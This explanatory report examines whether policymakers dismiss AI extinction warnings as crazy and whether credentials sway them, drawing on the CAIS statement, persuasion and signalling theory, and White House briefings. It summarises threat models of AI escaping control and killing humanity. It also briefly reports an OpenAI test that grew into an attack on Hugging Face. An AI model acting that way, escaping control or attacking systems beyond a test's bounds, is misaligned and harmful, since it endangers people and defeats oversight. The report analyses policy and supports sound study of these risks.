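# Whether AI risk warnings are dismissed as crazy, and whether technical credentials change how policymakers receive them

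## What the warnings say and what dismissal means

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have been telling legislators in several countries that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. In this report, "the extinction warning" means this claim. The people who make it have long expected to be laughed at. Many try to prevent this by citing technical credentials, either their own or other people's, meaning evidence of training or achievement in AI such as a degree, a research record, a prize or a laboratory post. Advocates mostly rely on their own experience to judge whether policymakers dismiss the warning as crazy and whether credentials change how they receive it, though both are factual questions.

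Much of that experience comes from short private meetings. By its own count, the campaign group ControlAI (2026) had met with 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March of that year. Volunteers hold such meetings too. A volunteer might have thirty minutes to explain to a congressional staffer (an employee who handles policy, meetings and correspondence for a legislator) that AI could kill everyone.

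The *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which Alon Torres (2026) published among his *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, sets out a plan for this half hour. It uses material from ControlAI and from PauseAI, another campaign group. The volunteer spends the first two minutes thanking the staffer and establishing credibility. The next five minutes cover who is worried, with a list of eminent signatories on the table and the advice to "let the names land". The volunteer explains the danger only after that, then moves on to proposals, questions and a request. The plan is based on a guess that staffers who hear the argument before the names will stop listening.

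### The claim itself

People who warn of extinction argue that developers may soon build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They say nobody yet knows how to reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend, so people could lose control of it, and it might kill everyone while pursuing other goals.

People who warn that AI could kill everyone differ widely in how confident they are. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In a *Written statement* to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, Bourgon (2023) told senators that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers build such AI before anyone solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want. In his account, AI could do this without hating us, just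 as humans have driven many species extinct simply because our goals conflicted with their interests. He also granted that the systems of 2023 posed no such threat. A senator could agree that AI might one day kill everyone and still think Bourgon was far too confident that it would.

Loss of control, the middle step in the argument, is a broader idea than extinction. It means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires only that there be no clear path to regaining it. Neither definition mentions deaths. Extinction is the most extreme outcome in the *International AI Safety Report*. Some experts find it plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary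 abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

A staffer who takes warnings about loss of control seriously but rejects warnings about extinction, having thought about both, is disagreeing. Dismissal means refusing to consider a warning on its merits, whether by ridiculing it, attacking the motives of the people behind it or ignoring it. Advocates who complain of dismissal sometimes mean only that they failed to persuade, and no credential can guarantee that an informed listener will agree.

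### Two public statements from 2023

Few advocates make the case from scratch. They lean on two texts that appeared within ten weeks of each other in 2023.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dates to 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. Their longer-term requests included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm that AI causes. They were concerned about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us and loss of control of civilisation, but the body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction".

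On 29 March, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in *Fortune*, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Decoder named researchers who had signed the letter: Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley; Gary Marcus, a critic of language models; and three people from Google's sister company DeepMind. The institute also invited the public to sign, and by August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatories.

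The other text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), more than 350 people had signed at release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the field's most prominent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Yann LeCun, a fellow Turing Award winner who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS noted that no leader from Meta had signed and said it had verified each signatory by email or personal contact.

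The pause letter is much more specific than the CAIS statement about what should be done. It includes a deadline, a threshold and a fallback for governments, so a laboratory that accepted it would have had to stop work. The CAIS statement names the worst outcome but mentions no law, pause or probability. The heads of three leading AI companies could therefore sign it without halting any training runs, and a professor who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it too. This openness helps explain how CAIS assembled such a list of signatories, but it also means that advocates can't treat a signature as an endorsement of a licensing regime or a treaty.

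CAIS wrote its one-sentence statement with dismissal in mind. It explained in a short preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to overcome this obstacle. Its announcement post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope that the statement would move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of views that people can state in politics without losing standing. The statement is a large-scale example of credential signalling, which means drawing attention to technical credentials so that listeners take a warning more seriously. One of the people who helped draft it had doubted that it would do much, because the pause letter was already out. He later thought it was far more useful than most of his other work, though he was judging his own project.

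### Four reactions

That drafter was Akash Wasil, who posts under the name Orpheus. In May and June of 2023 he held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staffers, which he described in a published conversation, Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He had half expected to hear "ha! Extinction risks? That sounds like sci-fi", but he mostly heard other responses. His account and those of other advocates suggest at least four different reactions, which the word "dismissed" tends to lump together.

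Ridicule means treating the claim as too silly to answer. In 2023, for example, reporters in the White House press room laughed at a question about extinction. A milder form is mocking the technology rather than the speaker, as when a British parliamentary staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!"

People who attack a speaker's motives ask what the speaker stands to gain and leave the claim unexamined. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2023), published the day CAIS released its statement, raised the possibility of a marketing ploy. That question is reasonable to ask of company heads with products to sell, but it becomes dismissal when the listener never goes on to consider the claim.

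Polite indifference is harder to see, because a staffer can listen for half an hour, thank the visitor warmly and never write again. Wasil warned that staffers "are supposed to be kind to people", and that none would tell a visitor he had wasted their time. He gave more weight to what happened afterwards, when only a minority sent him further questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work with him on proposals.

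Wasil also met many staffers who seemed sincerely worried about extinction but had no plans to do anything about it. He summed up their attitude as "I'm glad someone else is thinking about this". In about one office in ten, by his estimate, he heard that the member was thinking of introducing legislation or playing a central part in someone else's bill.

These reactions call for different remedies, and credentials help with some reactions more than others. A prize-winning scientist may well stop people from joking about the warning. A scientist independent of AI companies may ease the suspicion that the warnings are meant to attract investment. It is much less clear how a Turing Award would influence a staffer who already believes the warning but has many other priorities.

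They also correspond to three outcomes that advocates easily confuse: a legislator may hear a warning politely, believe it, or act on it. Polite indifference means hearing a warning without believing it. The worried staffers believed it but had no plans to act. Public backing falls somewhere between belief and action. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a sympathetic 2026 evaluation, credits the group with getting 125 British politicians' signatures in sixteen months on a statement recognising the extinction risk, and with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill. Signing carries some political risk, since constituents and opponents can see the politician's name. An amendment is an attempt to change the law, and it needs votes to pass.

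### Whose authority

The word "credentials" is imprecise in this debate because an advocate can draw on at least three sources of authority within half an hour.

Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and could then speak freely about the risks, can rely on his own technical credentials, but most people who go to these meetings need to cite someone else's. Leticia García Martínez briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she wrote that as a policy advisor she lacked "the authority or perceived credibility" to make the case on her own. If she simply asserted that AI could cause extinction, she expected the listener to ask how, and she would then have to prove it. So she opened with the CAIS statement and handed over the list of signatories.

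That is cited authority, the standing of experts whom a speaker quotes. Speakers can use it to supplement their own standing as well as to replace it. Bourgon leads a research institute devoted to the subject, but still quoted Hinton twice in a five-page statement to the Senate.

Standing may also come from sources unrelated to AI expertise, such as public office, legal skill or living in the member's district. Staffers kept asking Wasil whether he had draft legislation, and he concluded that people take visitors more seriously if they bring some. García Martínez noticed that parliamentarians engage more readily when they can see that a subject matters to their constituents, so she carried polls and press cuttings. The Future of Life Institute has relied more heavily on standing outside AI. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing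 superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), listed Hinton and Bengio beside Barack Obama's former national security advisor Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the actor Stephen Fry.

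The sources of authority are mixed, so it is hard to tell which one has an effect. CAIS sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, the congressman Ted Lieu and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. It also includes Martin Hellman, one of the three Turing Award winners CAIS advertised in its press release, who won his award for cryptography. García Martínez recalls parliamentarians looking down the page and saying, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Gates is a famous software pioneer, but he has no research record in AI. If the list does change minds, some of the effect that advocates attribute to science may come from fame.

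### What each kind of evidence can answer

Advocates' reports of meetings are the richest evidence, but also the easiest to misread. They record what people said in private and what they did next. But the advocate chooses what to report, and the legislators chose to accept the invitation. Nobody knows how the same legislator would have responded without the list of names. Even a participant can find the results hard to judge, as one volunteer did after meetings with congressional staffers (*Reflections on PauseCon 2026*).

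Speeches, hearings and letters are public, and they show what a politician is willing to be seen believing. That is useful evidence about a view that supposedly invites ridicule, but these records seldom show what caused the belief. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack on the company Hugging Face that had grown out of an OpenAI test, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He was reacting to an event, and a scientist's reputation isn't needed to explain the letter. Concern about AI can also be about something other than extinction. At a roundtable in April 2026, the worries of House subcommittee members included sensitive government data in chatbots and AI-generated pornography, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the Office of Rep. Min's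 site.

Surveys capture opinion at large, including that of people who would never agree to a meeting, but the results can depend on how questions are worded. In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the population agreed with the CAIS statement. When asked for a percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median respondent gave 15%. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had offered verbal categories instead, and an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely". The researchers cautioned that agreement with the statement might not translate into support for any specific policy.

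None of these methods isolates the effect of the credential, because that requires keeping the message the same and changing only who delivers it. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns each respondent a text. Half might read the warning under the name of an AI professor and half the identical words under the name of a campaigner. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is the messenger effect. A field experiment applies the same method to people in their normal work, for instance by emailing legislators' offices under different sender descriptions and counting the replies. Randomisation lets researchers attribute a difference to the messenger, which anecdotes can't do, but the outcomes they measure are narrow. A reply to an email is evidence that an office will listen, but it doesn't show whether anyone there believes the warning or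 would vote on it.

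## Why a technical credential might sway a policymaker

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) compared how people reacted to the same text when it was attributed to different sources. Yale history students read short articles on four questions of the day, including whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built. Some saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class called trustworthy, while others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1% called trustworthy.

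Immediately afterwards, a net 23% of readings under a trusted name had moved the student towards the article's position, compared with 7% under a distrusted name. The gap was widest for the submarine article, at 36% when it was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to *Pravda*. Students scored about equally well on the facts whichever name they saw, so the name affected whether they accepted an article's position but not how much they learned from it.

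This result gives only tentative support for opening a meeting with a list of eminent scientists. The main comparison rests on 61 students. None of them read an article without a name, so, as Hovland and Weiss acknowledged, the study can't show whether Oppenheimer raised agreement or *Pravda* lowered it. Students' prior opinions also mattered about as much as the name. Students who disagreed with an article (or had no opinion) but saw a trusted name found its conclusion justified 50% of the time, and students who agreed but saw a distrusted name did so 51% of the time. The gap between trusted and distrusted names had disappeared after four weeks. The psychologists attributed this to students remembering the argument but no longer connecting it with its author. A staffer might likewise forget the list of names well before a bill comes up.

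### Expertise and trust

Hovland and Weiss asked students only how trustworthy each source was. Oppenheimer also knew far more physics than the editors of *Pravda*, so the experiment can't separate trust from expertise. Later researchers treat the two as distinct parts of credibility. The persuasion scholar O'Keefe, quoted in LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source*, explains that neither an expert who misleads people nor a sincere person who doesn't know the facts is a reliable guide.

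A technical credential is evidence only of expertise. A Turing Award shows that the winner did outstanding work in computing, but not whether she owns shares in an AI company or wants funding for her laboratory. A policymaker who suspects her motives can accept her expertise and still not believe her. Her expertise may also be narrower than it looks, since designing neural networks is different from forecasting what companies and governments will do with them. Listeners may overlook this difference. According to LibreTexts' *Who Do We Listen To*, impressive titles create a halo that extends to completely irrelevant matters, which would help explain why Bill Gates's name impressed British parliamentarians.

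*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of evidence, found that highly credible sources generally persuade more but can be a liability under some conditions. If this research carries over to AI, the same warning should persuade more people when it comes from a professor than from a campaigner. The professor's advantage should shrink when listeners learn that she profits from being believed, and it may fade within weeks.

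### Cheap talk

Economists approach trust by asking what the speaker wants. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it has no direct effect on either person's payoff and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel proved that a sender whose preferences differ from the receiver's will reveal only which of a set of intervals the truth lies in. The receiver learns more when the two want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) later repaired mistakes in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem was correct.

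An example with invented numbers shows how the blurring works. An expert knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, and a legislator initially thinks every value is equally likely. The legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, while the expert always wants them 10 points stricter. Each person's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual rules and the rules that person wants. The legislator doesn't take the expert's figures at face value, because the expert would then add 10 to all of them.

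At best, the expert can choose between two messages, "low" for dangers below 30 and "high" for anything above. The policymaker sets the rules at 15 when she hears "low" and at 65 when she hears "high", the middle of each interval. The boundary falls at 30 because an expert who knows the danger is exactly 30 would like rules of 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. An expert who knows the danger is 35 therefore sends the same message as one who knows it is 95. If the expert wanted rules at least 25 points stricter than she did, nothing he said could inform her.

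The expert in this example already knows the danger perfectly, so another degree would make no difference. The policymaker would learn more from an expert who shared her goals.

A staffer can check some of what advocates bring to a meeting, so not all of it is cheap talk. Economists also study what *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Showing a staffer a list of signatories is close to this. She can quickly confirm that Bengio signed the CAIS statement, though not his estimate of the danger. But the advocate chose which list to bring, so the staffer would also do well to ask who refused to sign.

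### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can judge applicants whose ability he can't observe. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and abler workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs less able workers 1 and abler workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

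Suppose an employer pays 2 to workers with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would pay 1.5 for that education and keep 0.5, so he does better to skip it and take the wage of 1. A more able worker would pay only 0.75 and keep 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer can now tell them apart, even though education made nobody more productive.

Education signals ability only because it is easier for abler workers. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence pointed out that a characteristic can therefore be informative for one type of job and useless for another. A doctorate in machine learning is presumably easier for people who are good at machine learning, so it is a reasonable signal of competence. But it doesn't signal honesty about AI risk, because it is no easier for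 people who describe the risk honestly than for people who exaggerate it.

Some AI researchers have given up pay in order to speak, which is a costly signal of sincerity. Someone who believes that his employer is endangering everyone will find it painful to stay, so leaving is easier on balance for him than for a colleague who just wants attention. Sincere people can still be wrong. An experimenter could test whether listeners respond to the financial sacrifice by giving every speaker the same degree and varying only whether he gained or lost money by speaking.

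In Spence's job-market model, an employer eventually learns how good his new workers are and corrects his opinion of what a degree is worth. A legislator has no track record of past extinction warnings to check, so she could go on trusting the wrong kind of messenger for years.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can show how much the choice of messenger might matter. The numbers in this example are invented. A legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that the warning about AI warrants action. She then hears it from a disinterested expert. She thinks there is a 60% chance that such an expert would give the warning if it warrants action, and a 20% chance if it doesn't.

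Among 1,000 hypothetical legislators in her position, the warning would warrant action for 50, and 30 of those would hear it from their expert. It would not warrant action for the other 950, but 190 of them would hear it anyway. So 220 legislators would hear the warning, and 30 of them, about 14%, ought to act on it.

The update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Here is the same calculation for two other messengers:

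| Messenger | Chance of speaking if the warning warrants action | Chance of speaking if it doesn't | Ratio | New belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | about 14% |
| Executive with a stake | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | about 6% |
| Person who gave up pay to speak | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | about 34% |

The executive may know as much as the disinterested expert, but his warning is much weaker evidence because he would probably have given it even without good reason, perhaps to impress investors. Few people give up pay to speak even when they have good reason to, but in this example almost nobody does so without good reason. The strength of their warning depends heavily on that last assumption. If the chance of speaking without good reason were 0.1 instead of 0.03, the ratio would fall to 3 and the person who gave up pay would be no more convincing than the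 disinterested expert.

Suppose the disinterested expert has raised the policymaker's belief to 14%, and then another expert she trusts just as much tells her that the warning is mistaken. If he would say so with probability 0.2 when the warning warrants action and 0.6 when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is one third, and her belief falls back to 5%, where it was before she heard from either scientist.

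The effect also depends on her initial belief. If she had given the warning a one-in-a-thousand chance, the disinterested expert would have raised this only to about three in a thousand, and the person who gave up pay to about one in a hundred. So a legislator who thinks the warning is crazy can take credentials seriously and still not think it worth an afternoon. If real legislators reason roughly like this, credentials should sway those with moderate doubts more than those who find the idea ridiculous.

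A 14% chance that the warning warrants action might be enough for a legislator to ask for a hearing, but not to vote for a moratorium.

### A hundred signatures

Advocates rarely rely on a single expert. If several disinterested experts had reached their conclusions independently, the legislator could multiply their ratios. Two such experts would take her from 5% to 32%, three to 59%, five to 93%, and a hundred to near certainty.

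But people who sign the same statement have often read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues. In the extreme case, all hundred rely on one argument, and either all of them accept it or none do. Suppose they accept it with probability 0.6 if the warning warrants action and 0.2 if it doesn't. Then a hundred signatures are as likely as one in either case, so the ratio is still 3 and she should still end up at 14%. If the hundred fell into three groups with independent reasons, she should end up at 59%.

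She therefore needs to know how many separate lines of reasoning led people to sign. Additional signatures from people with the same reasons can still add some evidence, since each competent person who checks an argument might find a mistake in it. Decisions not to sign are evidence too. If a disinterested expert considers giving the warning and decides against it, her 5% estimate should fall to a little under 3%.

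Legislators might not think about lists this way, and might just be impressed by the length. Researchers could test this by showing some people ten signatories from one laboratory and others ten from rival laboratories and different fields. If people reason like the legislator in the example, those shown the mixed list would be more convinced.

### Who counts as an expert

In all of these examples the legislator knows who the experts are, but in practice people argue about that too. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) used "boundary-work" to mean how scientists describe science to set it apart from something else. They do this to extend their authority, shut out rivals or avoid outside control.

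One of his cases is phrenology. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe claimed that he could judge people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. For some time he had a popular reputation as a scientist, though the city's anatomists insisted that he wasn't one. William Hamilton, a philosopher, challenged him to name a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts were already prejudiced against him, compared himself to Galileo and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. The anatomists won the dispute. Combe failed to get a chair at the university, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section for phrenology. But scientific standing evidently wasn't all that mattered to the authorities, because he persuaded them to adopt rehabilitation programmes in prisons by arguing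 that prisoners needed training for jobs that suited their innate capacities.

John Tyndall, a professor at the Royal Institution in London, lost a policy dispute despite his high scientific standing. From 1866 he advised the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses. He wanted more fundamental research, while the board's engineers were content to decide based on what they already knew. The board sided with the engineers, who held senior positions and had built the lighthouses. Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

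So an opponent of the extinction warning can argue that Hinton is the wrong sort of expert without having to show that he is wrong about AI. The opponent can say that legislators should listen instead to the people who deploy AI systems, or to economists. An opponent can also accept the science but reject the advice. Hudson's *Boundary work* explains that scholars have used Gieryn's idea to study how scientists and regulatory agencies separate scientific tasks from political ones. If a scientist describes a danger and then recommends a treaty, opponents can reply that treaties are a matter for politicians. Legislators also draw such lines. Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, has a chapter on how the US Congress twice separated natural science from social science.

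Where speakers draw the boundary also tends to depend on their aims. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued against restrictions on publishing research that might help the Soviet military. It described university research as basic knowledge, far removed from weapons. In the same report, it reminded legislators how much technology depended on that research and hinted that the government was underfunding it. Gieryn didn't accuse the panel of bad faith, since science is both pure and applied. If he is right, hearings and press coverage should show people on both sides of the AI debate arguing about who is qualified to speak, and changing their definition of "qualified" to suit their argument.

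### Help with legislative work

Everything so far assumes that advocates are trying to change legislators' minds, but Hall and Deardorff (2006) argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists usually aren't. They started from the observation that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying is a way of buying votes or persuading doubters.

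Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about more issues than they have time to work on. A lobbyist helps sympathetic legislators do more on one of them, for example by bringing a policy analysis, a count of likely votes or the text of an amendment. One senator said that lobbyists could tell him in half an hour what would take him hours to learn by reading. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the office has to put in some of its own staff's time to use it. The legislator then does more on the lobbyist's issue, often by doing less on others. "Cheap talk will not do in this context," they write, because legislators mainly lack the capacity to use information.

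Hall and Miler have applied the same model to legislators who challenge government agencies' decisions. Trade policy research still commonly uses vote-buying models, but Serlin and You (2026) consider them inconsistent with a large body of evidence on how lobbying works, and present the Hall and Deardorff theory as the alternative.

On this view, an advocate needs enough expertise to be useful, with or without an impressive title. Hall and Deardorff point out that public interest groups with no money or voters to offer still get access to legislators, and they cite research that attributes much of this access to a reputation for accurate work. A policy analyst who has never published on AI but can draft a good amendment could be more useful to a legislator's office than a Turing Award winner. Staffers kept asking Wasil for draft legislation in 2023, as the theory would predict.

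Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists will try to change a legislator's mind only when her preference is weak, a public vote is likely to settle the matter, and the result is in doubt. They consider this combination fairly uncommon. When an advocate visits an undecided legislator's office and no vote is expected, only the first condition holds.

The theory is less helpful on an issue so new that few legislators have a position. Advocates have to win their first allies before they can help them, and credentials might matter a good deal at that stage. The theory still gives another reason to be careful with advocates' success stories, since the offices that accept meetings may already have been sympathetic.

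A field experiment could separate the effect of a technical credential from that of practical help by varying whether a letter to legislators comes from an AI professor or a campaigner, and whether it offers help drafting a bill. If Hall and Deardorff are right, the offer should matter more than the sender, and mostly in offices already worried about AI. A letter from the professor might still lead to more meetings, even if the offer of help led to more bills.

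## How journalists have treated the warnings

White House reporters asked officials about the extinction warning at least three times in the spring of 2023, describing the people behind it slightly differently each time. The transcripts show how officials answered and, in two cases, whether anyone laughed, though the reporters weren't running an experiment.

### The briefing of 30 March

The first exchange took place on Thursday 30 March. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), is dated 30 March, and Fox News, whose correspondent asked the questions, also reported that it was Thursday. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), in the *Independent*, and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* both dated it to Friday.

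At a White House briefing, a reporter joked that his question about baseball's Opening Day was "not a life-or-death question", and press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre laughed and agreed. Peter Doocy of Fox News then raised the pause letter. He told her that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks to society and humanity and wanted the administration to regulate AI, and he asked whether it would. The transcript records no laughter at this question. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" across the government.

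Doocy then quoted "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", who had written that without an indefinite pause on AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who called his delivery "quite something". "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" She replied that there was a comprehensive process and that the White House had seen the letter. He asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. She said, "We are taking this very seriously," but added that Doocy had laid out the risks "in a very dramatic way", and people laughed again. Doocy asked what could be more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. There was more laughter, and she thanked him for the drama and moved on.

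It isn't clear what people found funny. In the official transcript, the first laughter follows Doocy's deadpan question, while in Mediaite's version people laugh at the quotation itself and again at the question. Jean-Pierre's jokes were about Doocy's delivery. Still, he asked her directly whether the claim was crazy, and she made light of it without answering, which fits this report's definition of dismissal. Her talk of a process is weaker evidence of dismissal, because she was just as evasive that afternoon about trade with Mexico. The blueprint she mentioned wasn't much of an answer either, since the five principles Fox News listed from it include data privacy and protection from discriminatory algorithms but don't mention extinction.

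The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree. Doocy didn't name him, and the people who laughed had heard only that he was an expert at a research institute, so his lack of a degree is a poor explanation for their reaction. The same people had stayed quiet a minute earlier, when they heard about a thousand eminent signatories. That difference doesn't show that credentials mattered, because Doocy had changed both the source and the claim, which went from "profound risks" to the death of everyone.

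Doocy had also made Yudkowsky's claim cruder by leaving out the superhuman AI. In the passage that Fox News quoted, Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if somebody built "a superhumanly smart AI" under anything like current circumstances, but listeners heard that ordinary AI development would kill them. Jean-Pierre responded by talking about the pause letter, although Yudkowsky had written his article partly to argue that the letter understated the danger.

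The three outlets covered this exchange differently. Fox News identified Yudkowsky as a decision theorist, quoted him at length and asked the National Security Council for comment, but had received none after more than 24 hours. Asher introduced the subject as "robots and the looming end of organised human life". He described the institute by its history, its worries about AI and two past donors, Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin. Mediaite wrote of a "looming robot apocalypse". Neither Asher nor Mediaite named Yudkowsky, and none of the three outlets explained why he expected everyone to die, including Fox News, whose report was the most respectful.

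### Asked again in May

On 30 May, the day CAIS released its one-sentence statement, a reporter whom Jean-Pierre called Peter, possibly Doocy, asked her about it. He said a group of experts now ranked the extinction risk from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and asked whether President Biden agreed.

In Rev's commercial transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and Director Shalanda Young* (2023), Jean-Pierre made no joke this time. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of our time and said that "we must first mitigate its risk" to seize its opportunities. She said the president and vice president had told company heads to make sure their products were safe before release, but she didn't say whether Biden agreed. The transcript marks no laughter anywhere in the briefing, so it can't show whether anyone laughed.

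The White House transcript *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* for 31 May 2023 records laughter twice, but not when a reporter asked whether the National Security Council took the experts' warning seriously. John Kirby, the council's spokesman, answered that AI held both promise and peril, and that "we're taking this extremely seriously."

| Question | How the reporter described the source | The claim | Laughter | The reply |
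|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March, first | "One thousand of the world's smartest people" | AI poses profound risks to society and humanity | None marked | A blueprint and a process exist |
| 30 March, second | "An expert" from a research institute | Everyone will die without an indefinite pause | Yes | A joke about delivery, then the same process |
| 30 May | "A group of experts" | AI poses an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war and pandemics | Unknown | Government must mitigate risks, and companies must make products safe |
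| 31 May | Experts who signed a statement | AI could lead to human extinction | None marked | The administration takes AI's promise and peril "extremely seriously" |

The White House's tone became more polite, but the content of its answers changed much less. Jean-Pierre had already said in March that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously", just before thanking Doocy for the drama. In May, neither official said that AI might kill everyone or announced any policy in response to the statement. Nothing in these answers suggests that anyone at the White House had come to believe the warning.

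The eminent signatories may well have helped the statement's reception, but nobody in either May exchange mentioned Hinton, Bengio or a Turing Award. The reporters spoke only of "experts", the word Doocy had used for Yudkowsky. Jean-Pierre described the statement as a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs", apparently confusing it with the pause letter, which Musk had signed in March. If any credential influenced her, it may have been running a large company.

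The administration had also done more about AI by then. On 4 April a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be," according to Miller (2023) of the Associated Press. Boak (2023) reported in *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* that Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies a month later. Biden told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Jean-Pierre had said in March that she had nothing to announce, but in May she and Kirby could both cite that meeting.

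The CAIS statement also made a milder claim than Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die, one that an official could agree with in public. By 1 June, Biden himself was citing scientists. He told Air Force Academy graduates that he had met eight leading AI scientists and that some were very worried (Musto, 2023, *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*). This suggests that experts had his attention, though he had met them in person, and a list of signatures might have had less effect.

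Some journalists were less polite about the CAIS statement than officials were. A writer at Fortune (2023) suggested that company heads such as Sam Altman had signed it partly because it made their technology sound powerful. The writer also complained that it distracted from immediate harms such as propaganda and bias, and was sceptical about extinction but accepted that the risk might exist. Recruiting Altman gave CAIS a famous signatory, but it also gave journalists a reason to write about motives, because he could be suspected of trying to inflate OpenAI's value in a way that an obscure researcher could not.

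### What studies of the coverage measure

A few exchanges in one press room can't represent the whole press. Researchers have analysed far more coverage, mostly by counting which risks journalists write about and rating how alarming the language is. These measures can show how much attention a warning gets, but they don't reliably show whether journalists take it seriously.

Newspapers covered fears of losing control of AI well before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz analysed thirty years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, tracking keywords and how positive or negative the articles were. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports that they found growing concern about loss of control alongside hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare.

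*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared coverage before and after ChatGPT's release using FrameNet, a database that links words to the kinds of situation they evoke. "Risk" and "harm", for example, evoke a risky situation. The researchers picked out the situations related to danger, checked random samples of sentences and compared how often each situation appeared. Language about danger had become more common overall, and the increase was statistically significant. The "Warning" category's share had grown considerably, which the researchers read as a shift towards caution and perhaps even alarmism. They also noticed more references to unexplained "AI risks" and "AI dangers", which left readers unable to tell whether the writer meant extinction or biased hiring software.

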